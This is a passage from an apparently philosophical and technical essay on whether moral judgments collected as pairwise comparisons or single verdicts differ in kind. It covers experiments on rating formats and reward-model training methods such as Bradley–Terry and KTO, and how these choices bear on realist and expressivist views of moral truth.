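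In their last experiment, everyone used a rating scale, but some participants saw the two programs together and others saw them one at a time. People who saw them together rated the program that saved more lives as more ethical, while people who saw them separately rated the two about equally. When the symptom was eczema, for example, the programs averaged 6.7 and 5.3 when seen together, but both averaged 5.9 when seen separately. A survival rate is hard to evaluate without another to compare it with. About half the participants failed a comprehension check and were excluded, but including them did not change the result.

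These experiments are another reason not to replace verdicts with comparisons, since verdicts normally concern one case and comparisons always concern two. They don't show that one format reveals beliefs and the other preferences. People would also guess an ox's weight differently if they could see a second ox beside it, and those guesses are clearly beliefs. A realist can explain the results by saying that people judge better when they see both options, and an expressivist can say that people's attitudes respond to what they see.

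Consistency doesn't separate beliefs from tastes either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people criticize someone who changes a moral view for no reason, but not someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next. Actual moral judgments are less consistent than this norm requires. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants who repeated their comparisons after three days favored the same reply 68% of the time, and 74% of the time when they had first called it much better. The two studies differ too much in scale and method to show whether moral judgments are steadier than tastes.

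Agreement also doesn't show that people are reporting facts. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators making aesthetic judgments agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. One likely reason is that people use rating scales differently. Some gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, and others as much as 81%. Comparing items removes that difference, so it can increase agreement whether or not there are facts about beauty.

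### Does the format change the trained model?

Developers can train a reward model to predict the marks given to single replies. Wang and colleagues compared this method with Bradley–Terry training on comparisons, using the same prompts and replies. On RewardBench, the model that predicted helpfulness marks scored 93.0. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Training the first model further on weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7. Marks and comparisons gave similar results, and combining them worked slightly better.

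The format of the final test can matter more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on marks and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. They measured how much this raised the share of replies that beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the replies directly, the gain was 11.2 percentage points with the comparison-trained model and 5.3 with the mark-trained model. When people marked each reply separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0, respectively. In each test, the gain was larger with the model trained in that test's format, although the second difference is very small.

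Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), mentioned earlier as an alternative to DPO, goes further and trains a policy on single replies labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO scores a reply much as DPO does, but without the factor β:

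r(x, y) = ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In the simplest version, the losses are

desirable reply: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

undesirable reply: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

where z, the reference point, is an estimate of the average r of the policy's own replies. Training pushes desirable replies above z and undesirable ones below it. This gives the scores something like the zero point that comparisons lack, but z moves as the policy changes and doesn't mark the boundary between right and wrong.

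KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with DPO scored 40.0 on a test of school mathematics, while one trained with KTO scored 53.5. The KTO model still scored 50.0 when it learned from only one reply in each pair, which halved its data. These experiments tested general ability and the quality of replies, so they do not show that KTO teaches morality better.

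Most of the labels also came from existing comparisons rather than independent verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison, labeling the chosen reply desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They admit that this is naive, since a rejected reply may still be good. But the split is a useful test of whether the format of the data determines what a judgment is. If it did, splitting a pair would turn one preference into two beliefs, though no annotator had changed their mind or been asked again.

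The two formats also overlap mathematically. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a model with only two possible outputs, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, the same basic method used to predict whether people will call an act okay. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the kind of labels KTO uses to another type of language model and calls them "unpaired" preferences.

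KTO has something like a theory of error, because a label that strongly contradicts what the policy has already learned has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps when the label is a mistake, but they warn that it could also keep the policy from learning examples that are merely hard. On a moral question, those might include the sincere judgments of a minority. Developers who use KTO would be treating such judgments as errors because of the shape of its loss function, whatever they think about moral truth.

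### What the question and the use decide

Changing the question can change the answer even when the format stays the same. In *The Importance of Moral Construal* (2012), participants evaluated the same actions sometimes morally and sometimes pragmatically. Their moral evaluations were faster, more extreme and more closely tied to their views about what everybody should do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), 240 participants each answered one of two questions about dilemmas, "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". A close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. Someone might think reading a partner's messages is unacceptable and still admit they would do it.

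Developers who want moral judgments therefore have to ask for them explicitly, in either format. Both "Which reply do you prefer?" and "Is this a good reply?" leave annotators to decide whether they are judging ethics, helpfulness or style. A verdict does supply a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable acts, and the Bradley–Terry model does assume a single scale. But the boundary concerns what the data contain and the scale concerns how judgments fit together, and realists and expressivists can accept or reject either.

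The larger commitments come from how people use the output. A researcher who reports that most annotators would call an act wrong needs no view about whether they are right. Anyone who averages their answers to discover what is right must assume that some answers are better than others and that the annotators' errors mostly cancel out. Developers who train a chatbot on the answers can stay neutral about moral truth, but with either kind of model they still make those answers a standard for the chatbot's conduct.
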